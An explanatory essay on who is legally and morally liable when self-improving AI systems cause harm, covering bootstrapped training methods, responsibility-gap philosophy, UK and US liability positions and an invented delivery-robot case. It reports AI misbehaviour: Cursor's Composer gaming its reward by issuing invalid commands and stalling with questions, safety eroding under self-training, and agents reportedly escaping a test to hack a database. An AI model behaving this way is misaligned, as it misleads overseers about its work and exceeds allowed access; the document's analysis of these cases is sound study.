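# Who answers when a self-improving AI system causes harm

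## How a self-improving system learns, and what an injured person must show

A self-improving AI system changes its later behaviour by training on material, such as answers, practice tasks and scores, that it or another model has produced. Some systems do this only in the laboratory, before release. Others continue after release and learn from the people and places they encounter. When such a system hurts someone, the question is who is liable. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. Courts usually decide it by looking at what a person or company did or failed to do. But a self-improving system may cause harm through behaviour that no person wrote down, asked for or knew about. The company that trained the system, the business that ran it and the investor that paid for it could then each say truthfully that nobody chose that behaviour.

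Few cases on AI harm of any kind have reached the courts, as the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court noted in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Most of the argument therefore rests on general rules that courts developed for drivers, surgeons and manufacturers.

### The training loop

Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Modern AI models learn from examples, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. When a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it (the "weights") to improve its next output. Learned behaviour is conduct that emerges from this process and that no person wrote as an instruction.

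In bootstrapping, the system's own outputs, or those of other models, supply much of the material for the next round of training. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The system produces attempts at a task. In some designs it invents the task too.
2. A checker scores each attempt. The checker may be a computer program, another model, or a record of what happened in the world.
3. A training algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring conduct becomes more likely.
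4. The changed system starts the next round.

Errors can build up because of the fourth step, since whatever the system learns in the first round, good or bad, shapes the attempts it learns from in the second.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero improved in this way by playing against themselves, with the rules of the game determining who won. An early example for language models is the "Self-Taught Reasoner" in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-J (a model with 6 billion weights), a large set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question, and a filter kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer. The researchers trained the original model on that reasoning, used the improved model to generate a new batch, and repeated the process until the scores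 stopped rising. A model learns nothing this way from questions it never gets right, so they also showed it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger.

The filter in STaR compared answers and ignored reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues present this as a strength because nobody has to check the reasoning. They explicitly assume that reasoning leading to a right answer is better than reasoning leading to a wrong one, which is probably true on average. But each question has five options, so a random guess passes the filter one time in five, and the bad reasoning behind it goes into the next training set as an example to imitate.

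By 2025 machines were writing the questions too. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes small coding problems and the solver attempts them. A program that runs code checks that each problem is valid, works out the correct answer and marks the solver's attempt. The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a problem solved one time in ten is worth 0.9 and a problem solved nine times in ten only 0.1. This pushes the proposer towards hard problems that the solver can still sometimes solve. With no human-written training tasks, the system beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of expert-labelled examples, on a combined score for mathematics and coding. Zhao and colleagues also reported that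 a version built on Llama 3.1 occasionally produced disturbing chains of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment", and they called for more work on safety.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from short puzzles to long tasks in simulated environments. The proposer explores an environment, settles on a task, carries it out, and saves snapshots of the environment along the way. The solver then starts from the same point and sees only the task description. It gets a full score if it leaves the environment as the proposer did. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the snapshots it matched.

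Partial credit helps the solver learn from tasks it usually fails. In this kind of training, the solver attempts one task several times and learns from the differences in score. If it succeeds one time in twenty and makes eight attempts, the probability that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Under pass-or-fail marking, all eight would then score zero and the solver would learn nothing. With partial credit, the failed attempts get different scores, so the solver can learn from them. This also means that the system learns from stages that its own proposer, not a person, chose as signs of progress.

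On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the system completed 59.67% of tasks, against 62.65% for the same kind of training on human-written tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, generating AppWorld's data took its makers five months of human effort. A developer who uses bootstrapping can skip most of that labour and lose only about three percentage points, and that saving alone is likely to make the method spread.

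In all these designs, people still pick the starting model, write the reward formula, choose the checker and decide when to stop, but they no longer write or read the individual lessons.

This kind of training therefore depends heavily on the checker. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) treats obtaining a reliable score as the central obstacle, because errors otherwise spread from round to round and the model finds ways to cheat. Its remedy is formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Where no such proof is possible, another model can judge the output, but the quality of that judge then limits the result, as *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) acknowledges. No proof checker exists for good conduct on a pavement or in a hospital ward, so a system that learns there has to rely on indirect measures such as sensor readings, ratings and complaints.

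### Learning before release and after it

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages: collecting data, training the model at length on general material, training it further for particular uses, building it into a product, releasing it, and then monitoring and updating it. In the three research systems above, all the learning happens before release. A company that works this way can test the same finished system that people will use.

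In continual learning, a system keeps learning after it has been released or put to use. This is still the exception among language models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the current generation as largely static, because teaching a model new tasks tends to make it worse at old ones, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

At least one commercial product already learns this way. Cursor sells a programming tool with its own AI model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Cursor's engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science), describes how the model learns from customers through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. The tool records how people respond to Composer's work and turns the responses into reward signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens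 (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), calculates new weights, and tests the updated model for anything that has become markedly worse. If the results are good, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial against the earlier version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor also bootstraps before release. For Composer 2.5, from May 2026, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from working software, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the software's existing tests check the result.

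The line between periodic retraining and continual learning is blurry. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), scheduled retraining becomes continual learning in practice once each update makes only small, constrained changes to an existing model. Whether updates come every five hours or every week, the version that did the harm may be one that nobody examined at launch, and that probably matters more to an injured person than the label.

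### Three ways the learning proves inadequate

The simplest failure occurs when the system encounters a situation that was missing from its training. Jackson and colleagues describe a "train-test mismatch" between the simulated settings in which a coding model is trained and the real ones in which it is used. They say they can simulate a computer well, but that the person using it is much harder to simulate. They also say that a faithful simulation is far more difficult to build for robotics than for coding.

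A second failure occurs when training rewards the wrong lesson. Engineers use the term reward hacking when a system scores well on the training measure by means its designers did not want. Cursor's model Composer did this in two ways. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when a task looked likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

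Nothing had malfunctioned in either case. The training produced what the scoring rule rewarded, and the rule was slightly wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real customers complain when the work is bad. That is a fair point about customers, but it doesn't help a bystander whose experience never enters the reward.

The third failure is drift after release, which can happen in two ways. A model can degrade in use because real data diverges from its training data, as *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* explains. The system itself can also change. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that a model that was safe at release could become unsafe later if users deliberately feed it bad data or if it accidentally loses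 its safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety declining step by step as models trained themselves.

A real case can involve more than one of these. For example, a flawed scoring rule in a system that retrains every week produces both a wrong lesson and drift. Distinguishing them still helps, because an investigator would look in a different place for each: the test plan for an unfamiliar situation, the scoring rule for a wrong lesson, and the record of updates for drift.

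### The parties

The injured person may be a customer, or a stranger who never agreed to anything. The developer builds or trains the system. Suppliers of base models, which are general models that others build on, also count as developers. The deployer puts the system to use in a business or service. The funder finances the developer and may be an investor, a lender, a parent company or a public body.

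One company can hold two of these roles, as Cursor does when it trains Composer and runs it in its own product. Two companies can also share one role. Composer 2.5, for example, is built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, as DeepLearning.AI reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot published the model's weights openly, and a laboratory that does so may not know who builds on its work or what the resulting system later learns.

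### What the law asks

A claim for compensation of this kind falls under tort law, the rules on harm that one person wrongfully causes another. Details differ between countries and, in the United States, between states. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives an outline typical of common-law countries. In an ordinary claim, the injured person must prove four things.

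- **Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person some standard of care. Drivers owe other road users reasonable care. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that AI developers already owe a general duty of this sort to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that standard. Departure from an industry's usual safety practice is strong evidence of this.
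- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough for the law to recognise. The second half usually brings in foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind.
- **Damage.** The injured person suffered a loss that the law compensates. Bodily injury and damaged property qualify. Courts are more reluctant where the only loss is money, such as missed revenue.

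Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. An injured person must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. A defendant who took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, however bad the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect plaintiffs in AI cases to struggle with causation, since they must connect a developer's decision to a model's behaviour and that behaviour to a particular loss, often with several companies in between. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, see a more basic problem. They argue that courts can assign responsibility as long as either the user controlled the output or the maker could foresee the harm, and that a system that adapts in use weakens both control and foreseeability.

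Under strict liability, the injured person must prove the damage and its cause, but the defendant can be liable even if it took care. The best-known form covers products. A buyer hurt by a defective product can recover from a commercial seller if the defect existed at the time of sale and caused the injury. Broadly, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that product law entitles people to expect. Another form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, though van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts hesitate to add activities to this category. They also caution that American product law is less strict than its reputation because some of its tests are close to negligence, and that most courts so far seem not to count software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one.

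When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole loss from any one of them. The Law Commission of Ontario's final report on the subject quotes the province's statute, under which the court determines each party's degree of fault, each is liable to the injured person for the whole loss, and whoever pays can then recover a share from the others. In Europe this is called solidary liability. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's entry *Solidary Obligations*, it applies in every European jurisdiction, even where the parties acted independently and happened to cause the same damage.

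Joint and several liability matters when one of the liable parties is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Suppose a bankrupt company bears 90% of the fault and a rich one bears 10%. If each owed only its own share, the injured person would recover a tenth of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the rich company pays all of it and is left with a worthless claim against the bankrupt one. But the rule does not make a company pay if it has no liability of its own.

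### An invented case: the delivery robots

A grocery chain runs delivery robots on city pavements. A small developer built them on a large laboratory's base model. A fund owns 40% of the developer and has a seat on its board.

Every week, the robots retrain on the trips they have made since the last update. Each trip is scored on speed and on whether any contact was recorded. A robot that passes a hand's width from a walker without touching them gets the same contact score as one that leaves a metre of room, and it loses less time. By week 30 the robots have learned to pass too close to walkers, though no one wrote an instruction to do so, and one walker is injured as a result.

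Nobody reviewed the weekly updates before they reached the robots. The sums and probabilities are as follows.

| Fact | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| The walker's loss | €400,000 |
| The developer's assets | €100,000 |
| The developer's insurance | None |
| Cost of reviewing one weekly update | €2,000 |
| Chance of such an injury in a week, without review | 0.5% |
| Chance of such an injury in a week, with review | 0.1% |

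## The view that no one can fairly be blamed

Some philosophers think everyone involved has a good defence, because nobody told the delivery robots to pass so close to walkers. In their view, blame requires knowledge and control, and nobody had enough of either. The result is a responsibility gap, in which someone is harmed but no person can fairly be held responsible.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, because the manual allowed her to predict and control it. If it departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician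 is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, society absorbs the loss.

Matthias argued that learning machines do not fit this division:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an event only if that person had control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to experience that its maker never saw. The maker therefore cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a given situation.
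3. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than the operator, or runs where no expert is available.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible for what the machine learned to do.
5. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face harm for which nobody is responsible.

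The argument depends mostly on its second step. A programmer can find a mistake in conventional code by reading it, but nobody can read a network's weights that way, so its trainer can only test it and watch the results. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. The machine also improves by trial and error, so its maker has to allow some errors. Matthias imagined a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The delivery robots learned in much the same way to save time by passing close to people.

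The argument is weaker for systems that do all their learning before release, since tests done before release stay valid. Matthias raised two difficulties in footnotes. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, which he set aside as a different point. The machine's behaviour may also be statistically predictable, but he replied that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so does not help settle who is responsible.

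That reply seems too quick. A 0.5% chance of injury each week adds up to a 14% chance of at least one injury in 30 weeks. If the robots' developer knew this figure, it knew something that matters morally, even though it could not have known that a robot would hit this walker in week 30.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) made a parallel argument about war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, and asked whom a court should try for the crime.

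Sparrow thought it fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is the next candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. But a shell does not select its own target. Sparrow argued that the more a weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.

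The remaining candidate is the machine, but holding it responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow then added the premise that in a just war someone must be responsible for the deaths, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy. If no one can be, using the weapon is unethical. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, whereas Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines.

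Sparrow's argument concerns future weapons that act on something like beliefs and values of their own, so it does not easily apply to delivery robots. He accepted that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict it, the artillery comparison may hold and the officer remains responsible. The delivery robots are autonomous only in this weaker sense, so by Sparrow's reasoning the grocery chain that sends them out looks a lot like the artillery officer.

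### Four different gaps

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call them "fatalists" for treating the gap in blame as the whole problem and as unsolvable. The paper distinguishes four gaps, which the robot case can illustrate with a few added details.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the robots |
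| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew or controlled | Nobody could have expected the robots to learn to pass so close |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The engineers cannot tell the walker why the robot came so close |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The city licensed the robots but cannot obtain the developer's records |
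| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | Nobody at either company thinks that walkers' safety is their job |

One gap can be open while another is closed. Suppose the engineers trace the close passing to the scoring rule after the accident. They can explain this to the walker, which closes the gap in moral accountability. But if no reasonable engineer would have expected the robots to learn this from the rule, the gap in culpability stays open. Suppose instead that a manager read complaints about close passes in week 20 and ignored them. The manager is culpable, even if the engineers never work out why the robots learned to do it.

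In the case as originally described, the clearest gap is in active responsibility, because nobody reviewed the weekly updates. It is also the easiest gap to close before anyone gets hurt, since the companies could assign someone to review them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that gaps in culpability existed before AI. In a large bureaucracy, many people may each contribute a little to a bad outcome that none of them could have prevented alone. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, and its behaviour is harder to explain.

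### Releasing the machine as a choice

The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies Matthias's first step. It argues that a person can be responsible for an event without controlling it at the time. Suppose a driver knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. According to the chapter, someone who sends out a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon is in a similar position. They cannot know when an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what kinds can happen.

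The chapter also draws the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible for the civilians it kills, because he knowingly set in motion something he could no longer control.

This works against Matthias's argument about control. Losing control later doesn't excuse someone who knowingly created the danger, and hitting a pedestrian is about the most obvious accident a delivery robot could have. But the epilepsy example has limited reach, because the driver's condition makes driving unusually dangerous. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, yet we don't normally blame a careful driver who hits someone through bad luck. Knowingly taking a risk seems to deserve blame only when the risk is unreasonable.

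Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, come closer to this. They hold that there are no responsibility gaps, because each harm is either no one's fault or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real issue is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. The handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain when the consequences were unforeseeable. Judging how often that is true of self-improving systems requires evidence about what developers can expect them to learn.

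### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener also denies that responsibility requires knowledge and control, but he means something different by responsibility. He argues that people have a duty to answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. He owes the family an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason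 to avoid hitting the child. Since he can no longer do that, the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all had some part in how the lorry behaved. Many people may therefore have to answer for the accident, which he calls an abundance of responsibility. The difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people in practice. In the robot case, the developer could send the walker to the grocery chain, which could send the walker back to the developer.

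Kiener makes a good case that someone owes the walker an answer. He does not try to show that anyone deserves blame, since on his account a person can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care. His argument therefore does not close the gap in culpability.

In an earlier paper, Kiener (2022) asked whether people could close a responsibility gap at will. For example, the developer's chief executive might announce before launch that she will answer for whatever the robots learn. That would give the walker someone to turn to, and it could commit the company to paying. But agreeing to take the blame would not make her deserve it, and her promise would not mean that she should have expected what the robots learned.

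### Whether the gap exists or matters

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a gap can arise only where everyone took proper care. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders in a way that she could not have predicted with any precision. She is still to blame, because she was careless. Anyone who acts recklessly or means to cause harm is also to blame. Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

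This is a strong challenge to the inference that a maker who could not predict the behaviour is not responsible. If it was careless to leave the robots' updates unreviewed, there is no responsibility gap. If it was reasonable, the injury resembles other accidents that happen despite proper care. Matthias could still say that learning machines will make such accidents more common. That may be true, but it does not make them a new kind of moral problem.

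Simpson and Müller make a related comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is culpable in such cases. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes an answer to the hard question of whether people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they have for bridges.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, goes further and denies that technology creates any gap at all. Part of his case is that people can hold an AI system itself to account, by imposing sanctions and correcting its behaviour. This rejects Sparrow's claim that the machine is no fit target. But correcting the robots mainly protects the next walker. The injured one is unlikely to feel that a software update has settled the matter. (Whether the law should treat an AI system as a legal person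 is a separate question, which turns largely on who would pay.)

Königs also argues that a gap would be fairly harmless if it did exist. If gaps arise only when people have taken care, careless people can still be blamed, so gaps would not encourage people to stop taking care, which is the usual worry. This argument holds as long as others can tell who was careful. A developer that expects nobody to be able to reconstruct what happened has less reason to worry about blame, even if it deserves it.

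In reply to Sparrow, Königs says that an army can spare civilians, keep harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available without anyone being responsible for each death. Königs adds that it can show respect for the dead in other ways, such as building a monument. I find the first point more persuasive than the second, since a monument is a poor answer to relatives who want to know why someone died.

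Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is largely a dispute about words. Königs notes that if a gap had to be a problem by definition, he would say that there are no gaps. In contrast, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome.

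### Payment without blame

Matthias said he would mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, and he concluded that the maker could be neither blamed nor held liable. But a maker who can't be blamed can still be liable, because strict liability doesn't require fault. Königs makes a similar point about morality, that whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether they ought to compensate the victim.

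Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) builds on this distinction. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury, deserves blame for it, and has to pay compensation and serve a prison sentence. When a robot causes an injury, there may be no one who deserves blame, no one who has to pay, or no one to punish. A compensation gap arises if nobody has a legal duty to pay, for instance because the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the injury. Danaher thinks lawmakers can fill this gap with strict liability, vicarious liability (which makes one person answer for what another does) or a social insurance fund.

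The retribution gap is harder to fill. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. He expects people to look for a culprit to punish when a robot hurts someone, even though usually nobody will deserve it. The robot is not a fit subject for punishment, and its makers usually won't be either, because he thinks retributive blame requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

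The evidence supports the claim that people want retribution, but it does not show that they should get it, and Königs thinks the law should not cater to the wish. Frustrating that wish could still do harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, warn that people may look for a scapegoat, and Königs reports Danaher's concern that they may lose trust in the legal system. In the robot case, the scapegoat could be a junior engineer who happened to write the scoring rule.

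If payment is all that remains, the walker could also be left without an explanation of what the robots had learned, an admission of anyone's part in it or a promise to change the scoring rule, even if an insurer paid the full €400,000. These things have little to do with punishment. Kiener's duty to answer covers much of what would be missing, and it applies even if nobody was at fault. A settlement that included an explanation would probably give the walker more of what blame is supposed to provide than a cheque alone.

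On this view, no one can fairly be blamed for the close passing the robots had learned by week 30, unless leaving the weekly updates unreviewed was careless. The walker may still be entitled to €400,000, but the claim would have to rest on something other than blame.

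## The view that ordinary fault law is enough

An injured person could sue a company for negligence without showing that it was morally to blame, because a court only compares what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done. Supporters of this view think this test works as well for self-improving systems as it does for cars and scaffolding, and that legislators should not change it.

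Their best argument is that people still make the important decisions. In the robot case, people wrote a scoring rule that recorded only contact, decided how to test the robots, put them on the pavement and left the weekly updates unreviewed. Courts have long judged decisions like these. When brakes fail, for example, a court asks how the manufacturer designed and tested them, even though the manufacturer didn't choose for them to fail.

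Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators who write special rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop, that the largest companies tend to shape those rules, and that the rules are then hard to update. This argument has some merit, since a statute drafted around yearly model releases would already fit badly with Cursor's programming tool, which can change every five hours. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues from equal treatment that the law should focus on the harm rather than the tool. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm.

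### The UK taskforce's statement

The most detailed version of this view comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. On 7 July 2026 it published a legal statement on how existing private law probably applies to unintended harm caused by AI. The statement proposes no reforms and does not bind courts, but it may influence them. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

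The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists three features that the taskforce thinks create legal uncertainty: an unpredictable link between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the result.

The taskforce deliberately left learning out of this definition. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, written about the January draft, reports that the taskforce considered starting from "adaptability" but decided that any legal problem it raised would already arise from autonomy. That is mostly right, since a walker's lawyer faces the same opaque network whether it was last trained a year ago or a week ago. But weekly retraining also raises the question of when care is due. A company could test its robots thoroughly at launch and be careless in week 20. Negligence law can deal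 with that, because a company has to take care for as long as it runs the robots, though the definition doesn't help a court decide how often a reasonable company would check them again.

An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so the taskforce looks for a responsible human or company. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, such as one between the grocery chain and the robots' developer. The walker has no contract with either and would have to sue in negligence.

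According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks liability for foreseeable harm is more likely to fall on careless users and on developers of narrowly targeted applications. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable if the harm came from a use it could not foresee or that others tested too little. In the robot case, the walker should therefore claim first against the developer and the grocery chain, and only then against the laboratory that supplied the base model.

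According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks an application developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks. The firm calls this surprising because it could discourage helpful updates, but expects the danger of not updating to outweigh that disincentive. A developer that sends new behaviour to its robots every week would struggle to argue that its responsibility ended when it sold them.

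### When the system acts on its own

The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons quotes this passage in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* and interprets it to mean that developers' exposure to liability grows as their systems become more autonomous. Liability would depend largely on what the system can do and how closely people supervised it, or should have.

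A developer might argue that nobody chose the system's behaviour, and that its learning was an intervening event, like a natural disaster, which cut the link between any carelessness and the injury. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in its draft, expected courts to be slow to accept this argument, partly because policy favours holding some legal person liable.

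The exception for unforeseeable acts depends on how broadly a court defines the "kind" of act. Any developer can foresee that a delivery robot might hit a pedestrian, but fewer would foresee that robots would learn, over 30 weeks, that a near miss carries no penalty. English courts usually require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, which favours the pedestrian.

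The walker still has to show that someone was careless, even if the harm was foreseeable. Freshfields places the "highly likely" passage in the taskforce's discussion of intervening causes, which concerns whether the system's own act excuses a party that would otherwise be liable. Outside contracts and defective products, the taskforce's position is that a loss nobody caused by fault "lies where it falls", meaning the injured person bears it.

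Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two obstacles to proving fault that the taskforce raised in its draft. If software developed its workings through a process that its makers cannot follow, a court may struggle to judge whether they programmed it carefully. AI can also reach a goal by a route that a reasonable programmer would have found difficult to predict, which could include passing close to walkers to save time. A&O Shearman adds that the taskforce, although it thinks existing law is enough, accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. The delivery robots are probably well short of that level.

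### Employees, contractors and vandals

Vicarious liability normally makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful, but it requires a wrong by someone the law treats as a person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce concluded nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system cannot commit a legal wrong. The grocery chain could still be vicariously liable for a fleet manager who carelessly ignored complaints about the robots.

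Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes them stays liable even after handing the work to someone else. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust has to pay the patient even if the developer is to blame, and can then claim a contribution from the developer. A&O Shearman notes that the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe.

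Such duties are rare. They arise in places like hospitals, schools, care homes and prisons, and the grocery chain probably owes none to a passer-by. But an employer owes its staff a safe system of work, so a warehouse worker hit by the same robot while loading it would probably have a stronger claim than the walker for an identical injury.

Contributory negligence reduces the damages of an injured person who was partly at fault, but it never removes liability completely. The taskforce's example, as Mishcon de Reya reports it, is someone who follows a driving route planned by an AI system despite knowing that the route has serious hazards another would avoid. In the robot case, the walker might have stepped sideways while reading a phone. If a court put the walker's share of responsibility at 25%, a successful claim would bring €300,000 instead of €400,000.

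The taskforce takes a much narrower view of liability when someone else misuses an AI system. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that criminals may use its knives but is not generally liable when they do. A developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for liability to arise. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because people could do far more serious and widespread harm with an AI model than with a knife.

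When a system keeps learning after release, misuse is harder to separate from autonomous behaviour. Suppose teenagers keep blocking delivery robots for fun until the robots learn to push past people. The teenagers misused the robots, but the developer decided which trips to train on and could have left out the ones the teenagers disrupted. A court might well treat this as misuse that the developer should have prevented.

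### The American version

In the United States, senior officials also prefer existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Days later he rejected a government "liability shield" for AI laboratories. According to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, he also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test and hacked into a database belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

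David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wants product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the task force did not specify the consequences for developers that fail to do so.

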